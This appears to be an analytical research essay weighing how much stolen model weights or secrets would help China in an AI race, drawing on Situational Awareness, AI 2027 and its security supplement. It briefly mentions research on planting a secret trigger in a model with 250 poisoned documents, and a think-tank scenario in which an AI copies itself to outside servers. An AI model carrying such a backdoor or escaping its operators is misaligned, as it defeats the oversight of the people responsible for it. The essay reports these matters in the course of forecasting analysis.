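Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He estimated that the data centres of the time could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, which might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is a factor of 100,000. Spread evenly over twelve months, that is a factor of 2.6 every month, nearly as much as the progress previously made in a year.

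At such a pace, weights become more valuable than algorithmic secrets because the stolen model can make new discoveries, as in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner thought China could then immediately start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind, and the United States would lose any lead it had, along with the extra time that lead would have given it to make AI safe.

"Immediately" is too strong for a thief with much less compute. Researchers, whether people or copies of a model, need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same AI workforce and a tenth of the compute for experiments, a thief would advance at about 35% of the owner's pace. It would also have fewer chips for running the workforce. The gap would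 close on the day of the theft and then reopen. Aschenbrenner would answer that China may well build power stations and data centres faster than the United States.

The condition for this scenario is much closer to being met than it was in 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent several months investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and published its report in November 2026. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The speed-up was probably mostly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety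 policy. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, because Anthropic also had good reason to give its researchers more compute.

Doubling is much less than the tenfold acceleration in the essay. But Aschenbrenner now expects roughly as much progress in 2027 as in the previous three years combined, and superintelligence perhaps in 2028, according to 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a report on his November letter to investors. His fund's largest private holding is Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in this forecast. If he is right, the period in which he thought weights mattered less than secrets is nearly over.

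### What happened to his predictions

Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected them to pull away from everyone else as a result. The American companies have become very secretive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released a curve showing how well the company's models predict text. The curve contains no methods, but Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision to release it "took some consideration" because it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's curve, but 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms its models use or how much each contributes.

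Aschenbrenner did not foresee how much Chinese developers would publish. DeepSeek releases its models' weights and describes their design. The two-year scorecard cites Epoch AI's view that some of DeepSeek's techniques, including a way of running a model with less memory, are real innovations. Anyone can use these techniques, including American companies.

The gap to open models has not widened as Aschenbrenner expected. The scorecard puts DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, two leading Chinese models, three to six months behind the best proprietary ones in mid-2026, and marks the prediction as wrong. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on a lasting advantage for the leaders. The author conceded that the margin was not huge, and would reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. The scorecard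 relied heavily on Claude for its research, as did another retrospective, Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

Aschenbrenner's prediction was also conditional. He wrote that a few American companies would be far ahead unless their secrets leaked. A small American lead could therefore mean either that the secrets are worth less than he thought or that China has them. The scorecard adds distillation as a third explanation and argues that it makes the prediction look worse, because keeping methods secret does not protect a lead that others can narrow by using the product.

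Comparing released models may also understate the lead. In 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of the public ones, which Kannegieter cited against Aschenbrenner. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model. That difference is larger than the one between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, and even a few extra months would not produce the lead of several years that Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 requires.

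Aschenbrenner's boldest prediction was that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* article that counts Chinese spying on AI companies among the forecasts that came true. The article says only that spies have targeted the companies, which is much weaker than the leak he predicted. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, but he took Google's files in 2022 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner wrote the essay. No public case shows that a central method of a leading American model reached China by espionage within the predicted two years. Stolen secrets seldom leave traces, so the prediction is unconfirmed but cannot be called false.

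*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up by May 2026, but that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response he expected from the government. This does not undermine his warning, which was about weak security.

### Whether others would find the methods anyway

If competitors soon rediscover a method, stealing it saves them only the time they would have needed to find it. Aschenbrenner replies that methods used to spread quickly because everyone published them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* names two especially important advances that support him: the Transformer, the network design that replaced older ones in 2017 and 2018, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Researchers published both, so their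 rapid spread is little evidence of how long a company could have kept them secret. He also cites the Manhattan Project, during which German physicists never corrected a mistaken measurement because the Americans had kept theirs secret.

This was a good reply in 2024, when companies had only recently stopped publishing. They have now guarded their methods for more than two years, and their followers have stayed within months of them. Catching up also seems much easier than leading. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, estimated that the compute needed to reach three already achieved levels of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. A commenter thought this overstated algorithmic progress, but even half that rate would be well above the one in Aschenbrenner's calculation. A follower knows that the result is possible, can study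 the finished product and may be able to train on its answers, so it does not have to rediscover everything.

With a lead of three to six months, the secrets have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1.3 to 2.4, less than the threefold effect Aschenbrenner attributed to export controls. They would become more valuable again if AI sped up the leader's research and followers still took as long to catch up. If research ran twice as fast, a six-month lead would contain a year's worth of methods at the old pace. If it ran ten times as fast, as in his intelligence explosion, the same lead would contain five years' worth.

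## Why the authors chose theft over open release and replication

Aschenbrenner explicitly argued that he expected theft because American companies guard their secrets badly and China has every reason to take them. The reasons for choosing theft in *AI 2027* are harder to trace because no passage in the scenario weighs it against open release or independent replication. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave some of their reasons in the scenario and others in the security supplement and later online discussions. Readers can only infer other possible influences, such as the history of the atomic bomb and the demands of writing a story.

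### Models that stay in-house

OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so open release cannot bring it to China. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, made a more general argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that the best open models were a year or two behind those of the leading companies and expected them to stay there. He also expected an intelligence explosion to take only a year or two. By the time the leaders' models passed the human level, open models would be only somewhat better than the best models of early 2025. He thought companies would release few models during the explosion because they would rather spend their resources on speeding up. Once AI was good at hacking, Meta and DeepSeek would also come under pressure to stop publishing weights.

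Alexander overestimated how far open models lag behind the leader. The lag was three to six months in mid-2026, according to the two-year scorecard. Dean had already noted in April 2025 that DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the American leaders. If the lag is six months and the intelligence explosion lasts a year, open models at the end would match what the leader had halfway through. In *AI 2027* that would be Agent-3, which programs better than any human. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds only if the lag grows once AI speeds up the leader's research, which is plausible but a further assumption.

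His other premise, that companies would keep important models to themselves, has held up better. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described one such case to a commission of the US Congress in April 2026, in testimony titled *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). He said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The best models were starting to give an advantage in hacking, and outsiders could not try Mythos, a new Anthropic model that had caused a stir among security experts. Lohn argued that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. The companies also had lists of thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities, which made them even more attractive targets.

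Outsiders can learn about a withheld model's abilities from an insider without stealing it, as happens in *AI 2027* before the theft. But withholding a model does remove the easy ways of studying it and stops outsiders from training on its answers.

Lohn also called China's incentives "mixed". In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to spread as widely as possible models that are cheap and good enough. China blocks American AI services and, by late April, had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its leaders may fear depending on technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. They may also fear hidden behaviour in a foreign model, since researchers have shown that 250 planted documents can be enough to give a model a secret trigger. A stolen model could also contain hidden behaviour.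 The General Secretary in *AI 2027* has some of the same doubts about software at first, but drops them in mid-2026.

### Too little compute to replicate in time

The scenario's case against replication starts with China's shortage of chips. In its version of mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The DeepCent-led collective uses roughly half of this. But DeepCent is only six months behind OpenBrain, so catching up remains possible.

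The gap becomes too wide for DeepCent to close because AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is three times as fast in January 2027, four times from March and ten times from June. By the end of July, it has made about 38 months of ordinary progress in seven months. Dean estimates that DeepCent's own models at the end of 2026 make its research 1.5 times as fast, which would yield less than 11 months of progress over the same period. Without the theft, DeepCent would have fallen more than two years further behind in methods by August, or slightly less if its own models had improved.

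So the acceleration does more than the chip shortage to rule out replication, and the shortage now looks less severe than it did in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its public model of late 2025 with 10^27 operations and builds data centres for a run of 10^28. Kaplan's figure of 10^26 for most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that a competitive model needs far less. About 30,000 H100 chips could complete a 10^26 run in three months, which is 1% of the three million H100-equivalents that China has in the scenario's mid-2026. This comparison overstates China's position, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Even so, it is hard to argue that China lacks the chips for the training run.

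Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, the same gap the scenario gives DeepCent before the theft. Chinese developers have stayed that close with fewer chips and no publicly known theft of weights, though distillation has helped somewhat. The scenario's estimate of the gap was therefore accurate. It is still unclear whether the gap would widen as sharply as the scenario predicts, because nobody has yet seen research run at ten times its normal speed.

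### Security that lags behind the attackers

Dean also claims in his supplement that American companies will not be able to stop a determined state in time. To define his separate scale for secrets, he imagines ranking everything a company has learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of preventing an attacker of that class from getting more than a tenth of those pages.

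| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff with broad access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

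The early security levels follow from what companies stand to gain. Dean expects American companies to benefit more through 2025 from giving many employees access to the weights than from restricting access. Level 3 mostly means limiting the fast connections out of the data centres, and he thinks companies will accept this in 2026, once their models noticeably speed up research. DeepCent has little to protect while the best Chinese models are open. Its security then overtakes OpenBrain's because China gathers its researchers and chips in one place and fears American sabotage.

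The columns for 2027 cannot be a reason for the theft, because Dean assumed the theft when writing them. In those columns, OpenBrain moves towards level 4 with the government's help in response to losing Agent-2. The plot depends on only one figure from the table, level 3 security for weights at the start of 2027. By definition, level 3 does not stop a state. Lohn, who is outside the project, gives some support for that figure. He describes the American developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

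The table also shows that OpenBrain's secrets are never better protected than its weights. Dean explains this partly by how little data a spy needs to send. According to his appendix, stealing weights at the end of 2024 required sending half a terabyte a month, 500 million times the rate for secrets. His main figures give a factor of two billion. Dean states a factor of only a million, but this mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion because both calculated factors are far larger. Although secrets are easier to steal, China's decisive theft in *AI 2027* is of weights because only a running copy of Agent-2 can do research for DeepCent.

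The two documents conflict on a minor point, the size of the file. Dean forecasts frontier models of 8 terabytes at the end of 2026 and 10 terabytes in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is about 2.5 terabytes in February 2027. A file three times as large would have given OpenBrain more time to notice the transfer.

Dean estimates the number of spies by starting from a rate of 0.5% of the employees with broad access, which he describes as roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. He raises the rate to 1% in 2026 as China tries harder. OpenBrain then cuts the number of people with access from 2,000 to 300 within months, and the number of spies falls from 20 to three. At a rate of 0.5%, a group of 200 people has a 63% chance of including at least one spy, so the lone spy who remains until August is a reasonable guess. The estimate of 20 spies a few months earlier is much more speculative,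 because it is based only on the old rate and a judgement that the rate would double.

### The people behind the polls

Dean also asked security professionals at a workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024 whether a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. Dean calls this a strong consensus and a sign that current security is far from sufficient against states.

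The 27 were not a random sample of security experts. They had come to a Saturday workshop on AI security at FAR.Labs, a shared office for people working on AI safety, and people who expect such thefts are more likely to attend a workshop on preventing them. If the sample had been random, the share of all experts who agree would probably lie between about 60% and 90%. The 78% is also the share who agreed, not the chance of theft, since somebody who thinks the chance is 55% can agree that a theft will "most likely" happen.

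The poll question was also much broader than the plot of *AI 2027*. It covered the theft of any frontier model by any state within five years, whether or not the theft had any effect. In the story, China steals the leading company's best unreleased model in a particular month and benefits enormously. Someone could therefore agree with the poll and still think the story unlikely.

A second poll, held over Zoom on 23 January 2025, had ten participants. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government chose the researchers to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they gave 32%. With so few participants, one or two unusual answers can move the average by several points. Dean published the results and the sizes of both groups, and he used other answers from the groups to estimate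 how long level 5 would take and how much sabotage would slow each side. The polls show that the people he consulted widely expected the theft, but they are weak evidence of what experts elsewhere expected.

### Why China steals only one model

Soon after publication, a reader objected online that it was naive to expect China to steal a model only once or twice, particularly as it could also distill models from their answers. One of the scenario's authors replied that a later theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that the decision had been a toss-up. He remembered two main reasons for stopping at Agent-2. The first was that OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft much harder, which would force China to prepare for longer. The second was that China was only two or three months behind during 2027, so another theft was not worth the longer preparation.

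The second reason fits badly with the numbers in *AI 2027*. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose research is running at 25 times its normal pace, up from ten times in June. At those speeds, two months equal 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. A second theft would help at least as much as the first, which is presumably why the Chinese doves want to try again.

The first reason is stronger, but it requires OpenBrain to notice the theft. The ten participants in Dean's second poll gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. Dean raised this slightly, because the government in the scenario watches the companies more closely, and assumed that it would find out in that time. Based on the poll's figure, this reason had only about an even chance of applying.

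In the discussion, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario disagreed with the outcome. He guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights as well. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data, because models were getting smaller relative to the amount of reinforcement learning in them and distillation might compress them further. He also thought the security supplement should have considered the distillation of skills learned through reinforcement learning, although he expected this to make only a moderate difference. But he pointed out that OpenBrain builds only three major models before its security becomes very good in December 2027. Two thefts would mean losing two of the three, and an operation that takes months to prepare can succeed only a few times in that period.

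This exchange is the best evidence of how the authors worked. They thought one, two or even three thefts were plausible and wrote the version with one. The number of thefts in the story is therefore almost no evidence of how many they expected, though they seem to have firmly expected at least one.

### The atomic precedent

The atomic bomb is the obvious model for a story in which one country builds a decisive weapon and its rival steals it, and Aschenbrenner recounts its history himself. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Enrico Fermi was reluctant at first, but later withheld graphite measurements that could have corrected the Germans' mistaken ones. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

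In *AI 2027* the influence is less direct. Dean takes his rate of spies from the Manhattan Project, and Alexander explains the danger of a close race by comparing superintelligence with a nuclear monopoly. He argues that if one country is about to get such a weapon and its rival is not, the rival has a strong incentive to do something desperate first. Such comparisons bring theft to mind easily, but they do not show that the authors started from the bomb and looked for an AI equivalent.

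Soviet atomic espionage is a better precedent for the theft of secrets than for the theft of weights. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed on descriptions of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium itself. It tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved it a year or two. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have the finished model and could copy it at will.

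A rival can infer from secrecy that a result is worth stealing, which bears on Lohn's argument about Mythos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

A base rate for spies drawn from the Manhattan Project could be too low or too high. It leaves out spies who were never identified, and historians named a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos only in 2019. But Fuchs and Hall were volunteers who sympathised with a wartime ally of the United States, while the spies in *AI 2027* are mostly people under pressure. The frequency of one kind is weak evidence for the frequency of the other.

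### Exercises, dates and the needs of a story

According to the AI Futures Project, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, though another count puts the number of exercises at about 25. Participants play governments, companies and AI systems and decide month by month what to do. This format favours theft over replication. A person playing China can announce an attempt to steal a model and learn the result within minutes, whereas training a competing model takes many turns and gives the player little to decide. Whether the theft succeeds depends on the organisers' own estimates.

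A theft is also convenient for a writer. It happens on one day, both governments have to react to it, and it moves a weaker rival to within a few months of the leader. By the scenario's own numbers, replication would leave DeepCent further and further behind, so OpenBrain would have much less reason to hurry in the autumn of 2027. Open release would bring in dozens of countries and companies, which would make the plot much harder to follow.

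Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They discarded several complete drafts before reaching one they found plausible. There is no reason to doubt this, but keeping only coherent drafts will favour events with clear consequences, even if nobody intends it. The authors also acknowledge making some choices for concreteness. In a note on the Defense Department's contract with OpenBrain, for example, they write that they are not at all confident in that form of financing but wanted to name something specific. February 2027 is probably best read the same way, as a definite date for something they expected at around that stage.

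### Scenarios that use other routes

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and in how many developers control it. A state steals the weights of a leading model in only one of the five.

| Scenario | How capability reaches others | Theft of weights by a state |
|---|---|---|
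| Plateau | In one ending, competitors hire the leader's researchers, and an open model matches the leader's after four months | None |
| Big AI | Staff move between American companies; in one ending, a European company trains a competitive model | None |
| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself to outside servers; in one ending, two blackmailed researchers give away methods | One attempt, in 2032, which fails |
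| Arms race | China steals several recent models in 2027 | Succeeds |
| Take-off | A Chinese company develops its own models, and both sides publish weights | None |

One of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios includes a theft. The Centre chose the scenarios partly for their variety, so that proportion is not an estimate of probability, but comparing them shows which assumptions accompany a theft. In Plateau and Big AI, progress is slow enough for ideas to spread through hiring and ordinary research before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

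Arms race closely resembles *AI 2027*. China merges its AI companies into one effort, puts off the theft because it expects only one chance, and succeeds with the help of an insider. By June 2027 it has caught up, though it has trouble running the stolen models on its own chips and keeps them out of its military for fear of planted data. It then falls somewhat behind again, partly because it lacks the Americans' practical knowledge. The resemblance is weak confirmation of the theft plot, because the two projects were in contact. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for their comments, as well as Jeff Alstott, a co-author of RAND's report on securing weights. It also says it received informal feedback through contact with existing projects such as *AI 2027*.

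*Take-off* is a harder test for the reasoning behind the theft because it shares most of the conditions in *AI 2027*. The leading American company, FrontierAI, keeps its best model for internal use from 2027, AI has tripled the pace of its research, and China is short of chips. Yet UnboundAI, its Chinese competitor, stays close without stealing anything. It uses its chips more efficiently, and an alliance with a large Chinese technology company gives it five times as much compute. When FrontierAI releases an open model that is five months out of date, UnboundAI releases its own models two days later, and the best of them is better at programming. By the summer of 2028, both companies have almost fully automated their research.

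A follower can therefore keep up without theft, even when the leader withholds its best model and uses it to speed up research, if the follower has enough compute and its own models speed up its research nearly as much. DeepCent has neither advantage in *AI 2027* before the theft. China's leaders also want different things in different stories. In Take-off, they see industrial dominance as the way to global influence and are content to spread Chinese models around the world, which is close to how Lohn described China's actual strategy in April 2026. In Arms race and *AI 2027*, they come to believe that whoever has the most capable model will win. A withheld model with exceptional hacking abilities, such as Mythos, could persuade them of this.

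## What stolen weights are worth to the thief

A follower with enough chips can keep up without stealing anything, as UnboundAI does in *Take-off*. How much a theft would add depends on what the thief can do with the weights. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that whoever steals the weights has matched the owner's trillions of dollars and decades of work, as if the Nazis had received a duplicate of every atomic bomb built at Los Alamos. But he made an exception for GPT-4, which he thought would not do much for China without the recipe behind it.

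The comparison with the bomb leaves out that a model needs chips for as long as anyone uses it, and that better models soon replace it.

### What the thief gains

Stealing the weights saves the thief the computing time needed to train the model. In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates that training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 operations. When China steals the model, DeepCent's main site has chips equivalent to two million H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would need about nine and a half months to do the same training and could do nothing else in that time.

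Real models seem to need much less computation. The same chips could perform 10^26 operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, in about a day and a half. A thief who took one of those models would mainly get to skip the research that came before the final training run, including failed experiments and data preparation.

The saving also shrinks quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 falls to about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two.

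A thief can also train a stolen model further. OpenBrain makes Agent-3 by training Agent-2 with about 10^28 more operations, half as many as Agent-2 itself took. A competitor without Agent-2 would have to do both training runs, so the theft saves two-thirds of the computation needed to reach Agent-3.

The thief can also use the stolen model to train another one. Whoever holds the weights can see the full next-word probabilities, which companies rarely give to customers, and the developer can't cut off that access. The new model could be smaller and run on fewer or older chips, like Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3.

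Selling access to a stolen model is less promising, because answering customers takes chips and electricity, even though copying the file costs almost nothing. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in chip memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the owner's advantage. But Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state like Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee's post is a quick list of arguments and not a study, but the argument about price is sound. It applies less to China, which has large cloud companies of its own. The owner might also recognise its model, for instance by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase.

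### What the thief still lacks

According to Banerjee, the weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its owner built it. He allows for exceptions, such as a model trained on the company's internal documents that could answer questions about them. A commenter doubted that current models contain information about how their makers trained them.

Thieves may have to do some work even to reconstruct the architecture. A forum question, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, raised the possibility that they would end up with an inferior copy. A reply pointed out that the file lists at least the blocks of numbers and their sizes, probably with useful names. Thieves would also need the activation functions, small formulas applied between the blocks. Developers use only a handful of common ones, so a competent team could probably find the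 right ones by trial and error.

Practical experience is harder to replace. Lohn compares this to the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are difficult to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. He adds that companies are now writing such knowledge down for AI agents to use, which also makes it easier to steal.

Banerjee notes that a thief who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of the methods. Some of the scenario's authors consider the methods easier to steal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and "maybe even the model weights". In the case they consider more likely, the thief would have only the recipe and would still have to train the model.

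A thief does not get the owner's later improvements, so a stolen copy falls behind sooner when the owner updates the model often. *CloakLM* describes commercial models as files that stay the same across millions of requests. A copy of such a model remains as good as the original until its successor appears. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so a stolen copy could be out of date within a day.

### Models that can do research

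The most valuable model to steal is one that can help build better models. Banerjee's example is an imaginary GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A country that was behind could use it to speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that did not speed up research might not be worth stealing, because open models are only months behind and the owner would tighten its security after the theft.

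*AI 2027* measures this kind of help with a research multiplier, which compares a company's algorithmic progress with what it would manage without AI. At a multiplier of 5, the company makes five months of ordinary progress in one month. The figure already allows for the time that experiments take. It does not cover progress from adding more chips, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of the total. Dean gives these values:

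| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

The thief gains the difference between the stolen model and the one it already has. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would speed up DeepCent's research by roughly 30%, because its own models already speed it up by about 15%. The scenario puts China's gain from this theft higher, at nearly the full 50%. Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's pace in January 2027, would double DeepCent's.

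Real models now provide some of this help. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times normal by November 2026. At that pace, a year's progress takes seven months. They put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although measured progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted. Their figure covers all progress, including progress from chips, so it is not directly comparable with the table. A thief would gain less than the figure suggests, because competitors also have models that help them.

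### How far behind the thief would be

The calculation below, which is not part of the scenario, uses Dean's multipliers to estimate how much the theft of Agent-2 helps DeepCent. It measures DeepCent's lag as the time since OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level.

Suppose the two companies are level in April 2027 and their multipliers then grow exponentially until August. If a multiplier rises from a to b over four months, the company makes 4 × (b − a) / ln(b/a) months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so it makes 49.7 months of progress. DeepCent's rises from 4 to 10, so it makes 26.2. OpenBrain makes its first 26.2 months of progress in 2.8 months, so DeepCent is about 1.2 months behind in August.

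Without the theft, DeepCent starts April six months behind OpenBrain, where OpenBrain was in October 2026, and its multiplier stays at 1.5. By August it has made six months of progress, which takes it to where OpenBrain was at the end of December, just before Agent-2 appeared. It is then 7.0 months behind.

The theft therefore shortens the lag by almost six months. In both cases the lag grows by about a month between April and August, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the initial jump. The difference is larger when measured in research progress. In August, DeepCent is about two years of ordinary progress behind with the theft and about five years behind without it, because OpenBrain made so much progress in its most recent months. Both gaps would be smaller if the multipliers rose in steps instead of smoothly.

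In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August, more than the 1.2 months calculated by assuming that the companies start level. That assumption explains much of the difference, because DeepCent copied the February version of Agent-2 and OpenBrain had Agent-3 in March. If DeepCent instead starts April two months behind, its lag in August is 1.8 months.

| Assumption | DeepCent's progress, April to August (ordinary months) | Lag in August (months) |
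|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 stolen, level in April | 26 | 1.2 |
| The same, but the model runs properly only from May | 23 | 1.4 |
| The same, but DeepCent starts two months back | 26 | 1.8 |
| The same, but DeepCent works at half the pace | 13 | 2.2 |
| Agent-2 stolen but never improved (multiplier of 3) | 12 | 2.3 |
| Stolen model useless for research (multiplier of 1.5) | 6 | 3.0 |
| Agent-1 stolen six months earlier (multiplier of 2) | 8 | 3.5 |
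| No theft, six months back in April | 6 | 7.0 |
| No theft, nine months back in April | 6 | 9.6 |

In *AI 2027*, a delay of one month hardly reduces what the stolen Agent-2 weights are worth to DeepCent. DeepCent has a mixture of chips, many of them worse than OpenBrain's, and its software fails more often. According to a footnote, Agent-2 helps solve these problems, and within a month or two DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do.

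Whether the model can do research matters much more, because a stolen model keeps its full value only if the thief can use it to make better models. If Agent-2 were excellent at everything else but no help with research, DeepCent would be three months behind in August. By December it would be 6.3 months behind, compared with about nine months without the theft, so the benefit of the theft would have shrunk from six months to less than three. With Dean's multipliers, DeepCent is only 1.6 months behind in December.

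In mid-2026, China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for Agent-2. Suppose they steal Agent-1, and DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in October and then stays at the doubled pace that the latest Agent-1 allows. DeepCent would be only 1.1 months behind in April 2027, instead of six, but 3.5 months behind in August. The August gap would be smaller if DeepCent improved Agent-1 along the way. Waiting for Agent-2 puts China in a better position in the summer of 2027 but a worse one during the winter before it.

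The last row of the table reflects recent news about real Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The further behind a country is, the more it gains from stealing a model, provided it still has the chips to use it.

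All of these results depend on the multipliers, which Dean chose to describe a world in which the theft happens. The calculation can therefore test whether the scenario is consistent, but not whether a real theft would help this much. It leaves out the gains from additional chips. It also ignores the methods DeepCent's last spy keeps sending home until August, which would shorten the lag, and the tendency of research to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, which would slow the leader first. Finally, each multiplier is relative to a company's own pace without AI, and the calculation treats those paces as equal even though DeepCent has only half of OpenBrain's chips.

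### Chips to run the model and test its ideas

In August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. American companies together have 70%. One of the US government's contingency plans is to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, five times DeepCent's.

OpenBrain's share is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dean had expected the leading company to have about 9% around that time.

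DeepCent has enough compute to run the stolen model, but not enough to match OpenBrain's AI research. In the second quarter of 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run about 400,000 copies of its AI researchers. DeepCent could run as many with 12% of its own. But OpenBrain also uses 21% for experiments, 27% for training and 23% for generating training data. To match all four, DeepCent would need 154% of the compute it has. Even if it served no customers, it could do only about 65% as much of this work as OpenBrain.

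The table's half-pace row is therefore somewhat pessimistic. It would be right if DeepCent divided its chips exactly as OpenBrain does, running half as many copies of the model and half as many experiments. The scenario also attributes DeepCent's slower progress mainly to its lack of chips, so Dean's multipliers may already account for part of the shortage.

A thief with no customers to serve could do even better against a real company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. A competitor with half of OpenAI's chips and no users would have had about as much compute for research. Chinese developers do have users, but a government that considered the race decisive could make those users wait.

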